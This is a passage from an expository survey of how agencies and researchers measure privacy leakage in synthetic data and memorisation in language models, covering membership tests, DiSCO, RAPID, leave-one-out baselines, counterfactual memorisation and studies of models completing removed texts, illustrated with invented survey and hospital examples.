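Yao and colleagues ran membership tests, which try to tell whether a given record was in the training data, on each combination of three data sets and three older kinds of generator. They measured success as the chance that a test gives a higher score to a synthetic file made with a person's record than to one made without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic file passed the distance test and two related ones, yet the membership tests scored above 0.8 for some people. In the combination with the most failures, 12% of files failed at least one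 of those three tests. Excluding those files did not meaningfully change how well the membership tests worked.

Most of these experiments tested 100 unusual people in each data set, whom Yao and colleagues had selected as likely to be vulnerable. In one combination they also tested all 1,000 people in the training file. The score was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54, so the problem extended beyond the people they had picked. But a file of 1,000 is small, and one person would probably have less influence on a generator trained on a national survey.

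They also tested two diffusion models, a newer type of generator that turns random noise into records step by step. All 20 synthetic files passed the distance test. For most files, a membership test that used only the synthetic data still identified more than 5% of the people in the training data without wrongly identifying any of the 200 outsiders. The average distance did not predict how well the membership tests worked.

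These tests take a lot of computation. For the older generators, Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 models to build the test for each person and 1,000 more to evaluate it. *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Hafner and Sun, 2024) considers whether agencies with millions of records could run similar tests. Hafner and Sun find that the methods practical for files of that size often assume an unrealistically powerful attacker, for example one who can see every step of the training. Even ordinary membership tests usually assume that the attacker can train copies of the generator, when in practice an outsider may have only one synthetic file. The results may therefore overstate the danger from outsiders, but they are still good evidence of memorisation, because memorisation depends only on what the generator retained.

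### Matching on what an attacker knows

An attacker usually knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn another. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2024), in *Practical privacy metrics for synthetic data*, measure this with DiSCO, short for "Disclosive in Synthetic, Correct in Original". For each real person, the agency

1. looks for synthetic records with the same quasi-identifiers,
2. checks whether all of them have the same sensitive value, and
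3. checks whether that value is the person's true one.

DiSCO is the percentage of real people who pass all three steps. Raab and colleagues tried it on a Polish survey of 5,000 people, using sex, age, region and size of town as quasi-identifiers and a depression score as the sensitive value. In one synthetic file, 65% of people had a match, 34% had matches that all shared the same depression score, and for 9.5% that score was correct. An attacker who trusted the synthetic file whenever the matches agreed would have been wrong in about 72% of those cases.

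The score was much higher for a question about working abroad. About 52% of people passed all three steps, but 95% of those had answered "no", as had 89% of everyone surveyed. Raab and colleagues say that predicting this answer could "hardly be considered disclosive". Their software therefore flags any answer that accounts for more than 90% of the apparent disclosures. It also flags strong links between the sensitive value and a single quasi-identifier. For example, 91 of the 92 people aged 19 were single. The agency can then exclude these cases. In the 1994 census data, excluding people born in the United States reduced DiSCO for country of birth from 13.6% to 0.08%.

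These exclusions depend on judgement, and they can remove real leaks along with the regularities. Raab and colleagues also tried counting only people whose quasi-identifiers matched a single synthetic record. They dropped this as a general approach because it missed small groups whose members all shared the same sensitive value, like Ben's group at the diabetes clinic.

Suppose an attacker knows the country of birth, age and job of everyone in the invented survey, and wants to know who has hearing loss. The nine Scottish people in the training data all pass the three steps, and Clara fails the first because no synthetic record describes a Maltese teacher. DiSCO is 90%, entirely because of the link between job and hearing. It would be 100% for the ten held-out people, although the generator was not trained on their records.

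If the attacker knows only where people were born, DiSCO drops to 10%. The Scottish synthetic records differ on hearing loss, so nobody born in Scotland passes the second step. The only Maltese synthetic record shows hearing loss, which is correct for Clara. She accounts for the entire 10%, though the higher score did not include her.

Even this match is partly luck, because the generator took the hearing loss from the quarry workers. Another synthetic file might contain a Maltese teacher with good hearing. The agency would have to generate several files, with and without Clara's record, to find out whether her own answer had any influence.

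### Predicting the sensitive value

DiSCO needs exact matches, and an attacker can do without them. In *RAPID* (2026), Templ, Thees and Müller have the attacker train a predictive model on the synthetic file and apply it to real people's quasi-identifiers. Let *g* be the probability that this model gives to a person's true answer, and *b* the share of people in the original data who have that answer. The person's score is

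*r* = (*g* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A score of 0 means the model did no better than the class frequencies, and a score of 1 means it gave the correct class a probability of 1. RAPID is the share of people whose score is above a threshold, which is 0.3 by default.

In the invented survey, half the people in the training data have hearing loss, so *b* is 0.5 for everyone. Suppose the attacker's model gives quarry workers a 90% chance of hearing loss and teachers a 10% chance. For each of the nine Scottish people, the true answer gets a probability of 0.9, and the score is

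(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

Clara is a teacher with hearing loss, so her true answer gets only 0.1 and her score is −0.8. RAPID flags the nine people whose answers follow the pattern but does not flag Clara, the only one whose presence the file reveals.

Templ and colleagues tested RAPID on the 1994 census data by trying to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. It flagged about 72% of the 32,561 people at the default threshold and fewer than 5% at a threshold of 0.9. They attribute the high figure to the strong relationship between income and attributes such as education and hours worked, which any useful synthetic file would preserve. They also simulated health records for 1,000 people, and the share flagged rose from 25% to 97% as they gradually strengthened the link between the quasi-identifiers and a disease.

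The simulation contained no link to learn at the setting that produced the 25%. Some of the attacker's predictions may have been right by chance, or the generator may have reproduced individual records. Using RAPID only on people in the training data can't show which explanation is correct.

The default threshold is also lenient towards common answers and strict about rare ones. If a disease affects 1% of people, RAPID flags a patient once the model's probability exceeds

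0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 31%,

although an attacker who acted on that probability would be wrong more often than right. For numbers such as income, RAPID simply counts predictions within a chosen margin of the truth, by default 10%, and subtracts no baseline. If everyone in a workplace earned between £30,000 and £32,000, it would flag them all.

Templ and colleagues say that RAPID measures how often an attacker could be confidently right, not whether a person's inclusion in the data made the difference. They quote Dalenius's definition of disclosure in support. A high RAPID score is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

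### Class frequencies or held-out people

The choice of baseline explains most of these false alarms. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025), Francis and Wagner imagine an attack that predicts the sex of construction workers correctly 98% of the time. This looks like a serious breach against a baseline of 50%, based on the overall frequencies of men and women. But if 98% of construction workers are men, guessing "male" every time would be just as accurate.

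The table repeats the RAPID calculation with a baseline built from held-out people's records. A model trained on those records would learn the same link between job and hearing, so we assume it gives the same probabilities.

| Person | Probability of true answer (*g*) | Class-frequency baseline | Score | Held-out baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine others | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
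| Clara | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

The held-out baseline approximates the leave-one-out comparison much better than class frequencies do, because it accounts for everything the attacker could have learned from other people's records, not only the overall total. Templ and colleagues object that results then depend on how large and representative the held-out group is. Their software nevertheless has an optional mode that scores only held-out people. Comparing that score with the one for people in the training data would give an estimate of what the generator retained.

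An average over held-out people is still weak evidence about someone who resembles none of them. The agency held back nobody from Malta, so its control group has nobody comparable to Clara. Francis and Wagner avoid part of this problem by removing one target at a time from the original data and predicting that person's attribute from everyone else's real records. They also let the attack focus on its highest-confidence predictions, since an average can hide a few exposed people. In their experiments, more than a quarter of the attacks that an earlier method had labelled safe turned out to be risky.

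Francis and Wagner's baseline is hard to beat because it uses other people's real records, while the attacker has only a synthetic file that blurs them. Suppose those real records predict someone's answer with 90% accuracy. An attacker with the synthetic file reaches 88%, but would have reached only 80% if the agency had generated the file without that person's record. The attack still falls short of the baseline even though including the record adds eight points. Francis and Wagner would consider this harmless, since other people's records could have revealed as much. Under a strict leave-one-out comparison, the eight points would count as a leak.

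Synthetic data sometimes leaks individuals' secret attributes. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* reports that its attack recovered these values more accurately than knowledge of the population could explain.

### What the expert panel recommended

Because there were so many competing measures, Pilgram and colleagues organised a formal process to seek agreement. Over three rounds in 2024, 13 specialists scored 11 statements about privacy in synthetic tables and reached agreement on ten.

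The panel rejected using distance to the closest record, or similar measures, alone to report privacy. It recommended measuring membership disclosure and attribute disclosure instead. For attribute disclosure, it endorsed a baseline of people outside the training data. It held that only people in the training data can suffer a disclosure, and that an accurate prediction about anyone else is a matter for a broader ethical review. This leave-one-out principle conflicts with using RAPID's default score as a measure of disclosure.

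The panel also advised agencies to choose realistic quasi-identifiers instead of assuming that an attacker knows everything. Pilgram and colleagues had simulated membership attacks on ten health data sets with 20 attributes each, trying all 1,048,575 combinations of attributes. On average, the measured risk fell as the attacker tried to match more attributes, because a synthetic record was then more likely to differ on at least one of them. Similarly, the attacker finds Clara by matching birthplace alone but loses her by adding age and job. Two of the 13 specialists disagreed with the advice, partly because deciding what an attacker might know is subjective.

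The panel also recommends treating an improvement over the baseline as unacceptable only if the attacker's accuracy is high in absolute terms. This is harder to reconcile with the leave-one-out comparison. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a synthetic file raises an attacker's estimate of the chance that one patient has it to 30%. The patient's own record might account for nearly all of that increase, yet the agency could pass the file because an attacker who guessed that the patient had the disease would probably be wrong.

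The panel agreed that ε, the differential privacy parameter, is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to 0, and that agencies should run the other tests as well. Pilgram and colleagues note that researchers have described values from 0.1 to nearly 10 as small or acceptable. The advice to test is sound, because ε gives only an upper limit and the actual leak may be far smaller. But a value of 1 still sets a definite limit, so the panel goes too far if it implies that such values are uninformative. The paper's signatories include Domingo-Ferrer, Francis and Muralidhar, all critics of the Census Bureau's reconstruction work.

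The specialists could not agree on a threshold for membership disclosure. Some thought any fixed number would be inadequate, and others thought there was too little evidence for the proposed one.

### Generating records from coarsened tables

All these measures test a generator after it has been fitted to the full confidential file. Raab (2026) instead proposes restricting what the generator can learn. The agency produces a set of tables, applies its usual disclosure rules to them, and fits the generator to the tables alone.

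Raab demonstrated the method on 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh from the 1901 census, with 11 attributes such as age, occupation and number of rooms. The agency merges rare categories and groups ages into bands. It then counts people for every pair of attributes, which gives 55 tables. In 29 of them, some cells fell below ten, a typical minimum for publication. The method raises every count to the next multiple of ten, so 0–9 becomes 10 and 10–19 becomes 20. Because this inflates the totals, it then subtracts 5 from each cell. The table shows part of the result for people who employed others.

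| Employment status of employers | True count | Coarsened | After subtracting 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 3,398 | 3,400 | 3,395 |
| Retired | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Other | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Own means | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Unemployed | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Iterative proportional fitting turns the tables into a generator. It starts with a weight for each of the 50 million possible combinations of the 11 attributes. It scales the weights to reproduce the first table, then the second, and cycles through all 55 until the weights closely match them. The generator then draws synthetic records at random in proportion to the weights. It can learn that two attributes are associated, but it has no access to any individual's full combination of 11.

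This would protect Clara well. Counts of zero and one Maltese person both become 10, so Maltese records would be equally likely with or without her, provided that the agency had fixed its list of countries in advance. The drawback is that the synthetic file would contain some fiction, such as about five unemployed employers when Edinburgh had none. The method can also lose patterns involving three attributes at once, unless the agency adds tables for them.

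The Edinburgh results were otherwise good. Raab used the synthetic file to study which households had servants and reached the same conclusions as with the real one, although the confidence intervals overlapped by only 68% on average. Adding the noise for differential privacy to all 55 tables produced data of very little use, even with a total ε of 10, which leaves only about 0.18 for each table.

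Coarsening gives no comparable guarantee. Exactly ten employers had the status "other". Removing one of them would lower the true count to 9 and the adjusted count from 15 to 5, so someone who knew about the other nine could tell whether the tenth was in the data. Any count that is a multiple of ten has this weakness. Each person belongs to one cell in each of the 55 tables. If final digits are evenly spread, removing an average person whose cells all hold ten or more would therefore change five or six of the adjusted counts.

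To exploit this, an attacker would normally need to know the true counts for everyone else. Raab leaves open whether a powerful algorithm could recover them from the coarsened tables. Rebuilding the whole file looks unlikely, since the 55 tables contain only 2,120 cells for more than 51,000 people, and Dinur and Nissim's attack would need far more cells. Small groups could still be at risk if several tables narrow the possibilities for the same few people.

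Raab recommends checking the synthetic files with disclosure measures but has not yet done so. DiSCO and RAPID would probably still flag many people, because the tables deliberately preserve the links between pairs of attributes. A leave-one-out check would be more informative and, for this generator, would take unusually little computation. The confidential records affect the generator only through the tables, so the agency could subtract one person from 55 cells and see which coarsened counts change, without retraining anything.

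## Training a language model with and without a text

The direct way to make the leave-one-out comparison for a language model is to train the model again without a text and see how differently it behaves. An agency can measure one person's influence on Raab's synthetic census records by subtracting that person from 55 tables, but nobody can subtract a text from a language model's parameters in this way.

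Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. Let *S* be a random part of the full collection of texts, *A*(*S*) the model that results from training on *S*, and *M* a measure of how well a model does on a particular text *x*. The counterfactual memorisation of *x* is

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∈ *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*) | *x* ∉ *S*].

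E stands for an average over the random choice of *S* and the randomness of training. The first term is the average performance of models trained on the text, and the second is the average for models that were not.

Suppose a hospital takes *M* to be the probability that a model reproduces a whole text from its opening words. It measures *M* for a standard appointment reminder, which it sends to everyone in slightly different forms, and for one patient's letter of complaint.

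| Text | Trained with it | Trained without it | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Letter of complaint | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The model reproduces each of the two texts 60% of the time, and both are in the training data, so someone who had only the finished model and the data would see no difference between them. Retraining the model without each text in turn shows that other training data accounts for nearly all of its reproduction of the first text and none of its reproduction of the second.

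### One set of models for many texts

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to news articles, web pages and Wikipedia articles, with about 2.1 million texts in each collection. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the texts, because removing the texts one at a time would have taken about 2.1 million training runs. About 100 of the models were trained on any given text and the other 300 were not, so the same 400 models supplied both averages for every text. Their *M* was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly when given the true text before each token.

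Among the news articles, a report printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58, and a story about a suspended Texas student 0.28. Share option notices that a website had produced from a template scored only 0.04. The hardest texts, such as badly formatted ones, also scored low because even the models trained on them failed to learn them, so a low score does not always mean that a text is commonplace.

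Training 400 models on a quarter of the data takes as much computation as training 100 on all of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used small models, with about 112 million parameters. They also trained for 60 passes over the data, more than developers of large models usually make, and memorisation grew with the number of passes. Their figures are a poor guide to how much a large commercial model memorises.

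Using quarters also changes what the score measures. A model that trains without *x* also lacks three quarters of the other texts, including most of any copies of *x*. Suppose a text has *k* other copies in the collection, and a model reproduces it with probability 0.60 if it trained on at least one copy and never otherwise. A random quarter contains none of the other copies with probability 0.75^*k*, so the score is

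0.60 × 0.75^*k*.

The score is 0.45 with one other copy, 0.14 with five and 0.03 with ten. If the tester removed a single copy from the full collection, the score would be 0 in all three cases. Training on random subsets therefore reveals some memorisation of repeated texts that a strict leave-one-out comparison would miss, but it reveals less as the number of copies grows. In the news collection, about 38,000 texts had near-copies, and among these texts the correlation between the score and the number of near-copies was −0.39.

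A researcher can also use the same 400 models to measure how a training text *x* influences performance on a different text, by computing the with-and-without difference for *x* on that other text. In the news collection, the largest effects were between almost identical articles, up to 0.38. The effect was 0.04 for two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall. A researcher can use this measure to trace an output to its source even if their wording differs.

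Training only two models, one with the text and one without, would be much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because chance differences between two training runs are too large compared with the effect of one text. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, nevertheless prove that a single pair can give the right answer on average. They split the collection at random into two equal halves and train one model on each, using the same procedure. For a text in the first half, the first model is the target and the second is the reference model. The score is the average, over the tokens of interest, of

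log *P*(token | target) − log *P*(token | reference).

A random half that contains *x* is like any random training set that includes *x*, and the other half is like any random training set that excludes it. If a researcher repeated the split and the training many times, the average score would therefore approach the counterfactual memorisation of *x*, where *M* is log-probability and each training set is half the collection. This makes the score an unbiased estimate of that quantity.

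An unbiased estimate from a single split can still be far off. Suppose the true value for a text is 0.05, and four splits give −0.10, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.08. Their average is 0.05, but the second split alone would give an estimate four times too large. A single pair of models is therefore best for averages over many texts, or for effects so large that chance could hardly produce them, such as a telephone number that has a probability of 0.65 under one model and one in a billion under the other. Other researchers look for scores that don't require retraining, as in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

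### Why models may have to memorise rare cases

Zhang and colleagues adapted their formula from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which defined it for models that sort examples into classes. Feldman argued that such a model sometimes has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible.

He treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one species of bird from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern called a long tail. In a training set, some groups will have exactly one member. If the other examples give no clue to that member's class, the model can classify that member correctly only by memorising it.

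Whether memorising a group's only training example is worthwhile depends on how common the group is outside the training set. If the group makes up about 1/*n* of the population, more of its members will turn up later, and the model will classify them better because it memorised the first. If the group is far rarer, memorising its one example brings almost no benefit. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless examples to capture the useful ones.

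In its simplest form, Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so:

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-only examples that the model gets wrong).

If α is the frequency of a group in the population, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(*n*−1)].

The expression α(1 − α)^(*n*−1) is proportional to the chance that the group appears exactly once among *n* examples. τ₁ is therefore the average frequency of the groups that appeared once. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, in which the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*. A model that merely guesses the class of these examples, out of ten equally common classes, gets nine in ten of them wrong. Its error rises by about

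0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 7 percentage points,

on top of a lowest possible error of about 15%.

Survey statisticians face the same uncertainty, because a person whose record is unique in a sample may or may not be unique in the population. Agencies worry about the people who are unique in the population, and memorising their records does not make a model more accurate for anyone else. But a model that memorises every once-only record to gain accuracy from the others will memorise theirs too. Clara, the only Maltese resident in the invented survey, would lose her privacy this way.

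Differential privacy with a small ε prevents a model from memorising individual labels, so by Feldman's argument it should reduce accuracy. He cites an experiment in which differential privacy lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Some of that loss, even on common cases, could come from the noise that differential privacy adds.

The theorem concerns class labels, but a language model can memorise much more than labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of features. Neither argument implies that memorising a patient's telephone number is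 useful. If the hospital has only one note about a rare disease, memorising which symptoms go with the diagnosis may help the next patient who has it, but memorising the telephone number in the same note will not.

Models memorise such details anyway. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 invented job applications. In 20 of them, the model had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. As is standard, they stopped training when performance on new examples stopped improving. These models memorised the 20 numbers far more strongly than models trained on those 20 applications alone. Because the other 1,980 applications kept improving overall performance, training ran for several more passes through the data, and each pass gave the model another chance to memorise the numbers.

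The same researchers then penalised the target model whenever it gave a token more probability than the reference model did. This reduced memorisation of the 20 numbers to close to the level of an untrained model, with almost no loss of performance on new applications. Feldman's argument therefore justifies memorising a rare case only where the model can learn something about other cases from it.

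### The best score reachable without the text

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that counterfactual memorisation still counts some ordinary learning as memorisation. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted many of the words from grammar and meaning, and so needs to memorise less. A fair measure should subtract the best prediction a model could have made from its knowledge of the language.

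They measure performance by loss, the average of −log *P* over the tokens of a text, so a lower loss is better. Let *U*ₑ be the loss on a text after *e* passes through training data that include it, and *V*ₑ the loss after *e* passes through the same data without it. They write the two kinds of memorisation as

counterfactual = (*V*ₑ − *U*ₑ) / *V*ₑ,

contextual = (min *V* − *U*ₑ) / min *V*,

where min *V* is the lowest loss that the model without the text reaches at any point in training. A negative result counts as zero. Invented figures show how the two differ.

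| Passes | Loss with the text | Loss without it | Counterfactual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 75% | 60% |

After two passes, the model that trained on the text has the lower loss on it. But the other model will reach a loss of 1.0 without training on the text, so the gap may only mean that the first model learned the language a little sooner. After ten passes, the second model's loss on this text has risen because it has started to memorise others. The counterfactual score counts that rise as memorisation by the first model, while the contextual score does not. Since min *V* is never higher than *V*ₑ, the contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual one, and contextual memorisation never begins earlier than counterfactual memorisation.

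Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 openly available models, mostly on artificial languages with known grammars. They compared both scores with a simpler test that counts a text as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold. In an experiment with three strings of symbols, the simpler test flagged the most frequent string first, while both scores flagged it last because the model had already learned most of that string's structure from the rest of the training data. When the researchers enlarged the training set from 16 strings to 1,024, measured memorisation rose under the simpler test and fell under both scores.

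Contextual memorisation takes even more computing, because the tester has to track the model trained without the text throughout its training. To avoid retraining for every string, Ghosh and colleagues substituted the loss on an unseen string of similar frequency. This worked well in their artificial languages, but a comparable unseen text is harder to find for something like a letter of complaint.

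Counterfactual memorisation, the looser measure, is the more natural one for disclosure control. Contextual memorisation resembles Francis and Wagner's baseline for synthetic data, under which a leak doesn't count if other people's records could have revealed as much. But a patient whose note the hospital used is affected by the model the hospital actually released. If that model reveals more than the same training would have without the note, it hardly helps the patient that a model stopped at a better point in training could have made the same prediction without it. Ghosh and colleagues also associate counterfactual memorisation with privacy and contextual memorisation with the quality of learning.

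### Code models before and after further training

Nobody can retrain the largest models hundreds of times, but developers sometimes publish copies from different stages of training. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used such copies to test whether models reproduce computer programs from their training data. For their largest target model, OLMo-3-32B (32 billion parameters), the reference model was a copy saved before the training stage that included the programs.

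They selected functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, and kept those with logic that an owner might want to protect. They gave each model a function's opening line and the code before it, and had the model write the rest of the function. They counted the result as a near-verbatim match if it scored at least 0.75 against the original on a standard measure of shared token sequences. To test for a functional match, an AI agent ran the original and the model's version on ten sets of inputs, and the two had to behave identically at least 80% of the time.

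On one collection of 5,000 Python functions, the target produced near-verbatim matches for 1.6%, or about 80. The reference model, which had not yet reached this stage of training, produced them for 1.2%, or about 60. The target alone matched 0.5%, or about 25. A simple search for matches would therefore have reported about three times as many memorised functions as the comparison supports. On other collections the reference model matched more often, with up to 4.3% near-verbatim matches for Rust and up to 6.3% functional matches for C.

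The functional test also found cases that a text search misses. In one, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target wrote a differently structured function that behaved the same way on 80% of the inputs, while the reference's version never did. For OLMo-3-32B, 1.0% to 3.4% of functions matched in behaviour only for the target and shared little text with the original. Across all models tested, the range was 0.3% to 3.4%.

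Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is less controlled than one between random halves. The target model had trained on much more than the selected functions, so it may have become better at programming in general, which would inflate the count. Some of the functions were also in the reference model's earlier training data, which would lower the count, because a function that both models had memorised looks like generalisation.

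Functions that the target reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had, on average, 83 others with similar meaning in the same training data, compared with 14 for functions that it did not reproduce. The reference model skipped that whole stage of training, so it lacked all of these similar functions. Removing just one of the 83 might have changed nothing. The experiment may therefore have found logic that the target learned from many similar functions rather than from any single one.

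### Predicting what a model will memorise

Agencies look for risky records before they release a file, when they can still suppress or alter them. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) propose a similar check before fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller collection. They used collections of a million 128-token passages. They called a passage memorised if the fine-tuned model, given the passage's first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. They excluded passages that the original model could already complete.

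The check needs one earlier fine-tuning run to show which passages a model memorised. The researchers then trained a classifier to recognise such passages from features computable before fine-tuning. These included how far a passage compresses, how well the original model predicts it, and how much a single training step on it lowers the model's loss on it. In most tests, the classifier ranked a memorised passage above an unmemorised one at least 90% of the time. It also worked on new kinds of text and on other families of models, though less well on conversations with chatbots.

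In a new collection of web text, the 1% of passages with the highest predicted risk included 92–99% of those the models later memorised. For chatbot conversations, the figure was only 6.5–9%, partly because memorisation was much more common. When the researchers removed the riskiest 10% of passages and fine-tuned a model again, the share of passages it memorised fell from 3.72% to 1.87% for computer code and from 0.039% to zero for web text. Removing a random 10% made little difference.

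This is like an agency suppressing its riskiest cells, except that an agency looks for people who are unusual. Borkar and colleagues found that memorised passages generally shared more wording with the rest of the fine-tuning data than other passages that were equally easy to learn, so many of the flagged passages may be templates that expose nobody. The classifier learns from exact completions, not from comparing models trained with and without each passage, so it predicts which texts a model will repeat, whether or not any single text caused the repetition.

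The check can also miss a short secret. If the model learns a patient's telephone number but gets one word wrong elsewhere in the 50 tokens, the passage does not count as memorised. A hospital using this method would still need to search its notes for names, numbers and rare conditions.

### Texts that a model completes after their removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's ability to complete a text exactly shows that the text was in its training data. They trained a model, deleted the texts it could complete, and trained again. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every page, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the other 25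 exactly. It did for 151,598 texts.

They then removed these texts from the data in four ways, each stricter than the last, and trained a model from scratch each time. The mildest filter deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. The others moved a 50-token window along the data and deleted its contents wherever they shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with any of the texts.

| Deleted from the training data | Share of data kept | Texts still completed | Approximate number |
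|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 99.95% | 40% | 60,700 |
| Passages sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% | 12,100 |
| Passages sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% | 3,900 |
| Passages sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% | 1,700 |

After the mildest filter, the model could still complete two fifths of the texts, although none of them was in its training data. A larger model with 2.8 billion parameters did about the same.

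As the next row of the table shows, the rate fell from 40% to 8% when Liu and colleagues also removed passages that shared 20 tokens in a row, so about four fifths of the surviving completions seem to have depended on such passages. One of the deleted texts quoted the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution. Other pages quoted it too, but one left out a few words and another changed the punctuation and capital letters, so the exact filter missed them. The researchers searched for near-copies of six randomly chosen surviving texts and found some for each. The search took too many resources to repeat for more texts.

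With the strictest filter, most of the surviving texts followed an obvious pattern, such as the letters of the alphabet or the ten times table. A model can continue these without memorising any particular page. Liu and colleagues found no surviving text that the model seemed to have composed more creatively. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the mildest version of the experiment on another model, removing 1,000 texts. It noted that many of the texts this model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate.

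A second experiment showed that a model can learn a text from damaged copies. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. When they replaced every second token with a random one, the versions shared no two consecutive tokens with the original, except by chance. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce the original exactly, because different versions preserved different tokens. Training on separate 25-token pieces surrounded by random tokens worked much less well. Because the researchers made the altered versions from the original, the training data contained its information, even though a search for the text would have found nothing.

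Many of the 60,700 surviving texts are better described as memorised from near-copies, but a leave-one-out comparison that removes only exact copies would count them as generalisation. This also matters to people who ask a developer to delete a text, because a model retrained without the text may still reproduce it, even though such retraining is widely accepted as the ideal form of deletion.

### One copy, all near-copies or one person

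A census tries to record each person once, so deleting one record removes what that person contributed. A collection of texts has no such natural unit to leave out, because one page may describe fifty people, and one person may appear on hundreds of pages that other people wrote.

Suppose a doctor's note about a patient was forwarded to five departments, each of which added a line. The patient's telephone number is also on several booking forms. The hospital trains a model on all these documents and then retrains it after removing different amounts of them. These invented figures show the probability that each model gives to the number after the patient's name.

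| Removed before training | Probability of the telephone number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 |
| One copy of the note | 0.64 |
| All near-copies of the note | 0.40 |
| Every document with information about the patient | one in a billion |

If the hospital removed only one copy, it would conclude that the model had generalised, although the model could not have learned the number from any other patient's documents. Removing all the near-copies shows how much the model learned from the note, which the doctor who wrote it might want to know. Only the last comparison shows how much the model depends on the patient's information, and it is the closest to removing one person from a census.

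Differential privacy also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital treats each document as one record and sets ε = 1, a patient with ten documents gets only the very weak protection of ε = 10. To keep ε at 1 for every patient, the hospital would have to count all the documents about a patient as one record.

Removing too much causes the opposite mistake. If the hospital deleted every note that mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the retrained model could no longer complete the diagnosis from the patient's symptoms, but that would not mean the original model had memorised any one patient's diagnosis. Liu and colleagues' strictest filter comes close to this, because it deleted 31% of the training data. Some of the completions that disappeared may have depended on ordinary phrases found on thousands of unrelated pages.

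Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar texts as the unit. This works well for testing whether a model has memorised a particular text, such as a poem that appears on many websites. It works less well for testing whether a model discloses information about a person, because a news report and a booking form can contain the same private fact in entirely different words, while two patients' appointment reminders can be almost identical. That test has to group texts by the person they describe.

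A hospital can do much of this with patient numbers. It could use them to put all of a patient's documents in the same half of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' random split, so that the reference model trains on none of them. The developer of a model trained on web pages has no such numbers. Different people can share a name, and some pages describe a person without naming them. If the developer misses a page, the reference model may learn the same fact from it, and the test will then understate how much the target model has memorised about that person.

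## Common phrases mistaken for memorised text

Most people who test a language model for memorisation cannot retrain it with some of its texts left out. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh propose a test that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. Their example is the sentence "The murder was committed by John Doe". "John Doe" is a common placeholder for an unnamed man, so a model could complete the sentence correctly without having memorised any text that contains it.

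### The prior-aware score

The test compares the probability of a suffix after its own prefix, *P*(*s* | *p*), with its average probability after prefixes chosen at random from the training data, *P*(*s*). Tiwari and colleagues count a training text as memorised if

*P*(*s* | *p*) > *m* and *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*) > *n*.

The threshold *m* excludes texts the model would hardly ever reproduce. It is 0.01 for suffixes of four tokens and 0.0001 for suffixes of fifty. The threshold *n* excludes suffixes that are nearly as likely elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals *P*(*p* | *s*) / *P*(*p*), so it is high when the suffix is a strong clue to the words before it.

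Nobody can average over every possible prefix, so the tester draws *c* prefixes *q*₁, …, *q*_*c* from the training data and calculates

[*P*(*s* | *q*₁) + … + *P*(*s* | *q*_*c*)] / *c*.

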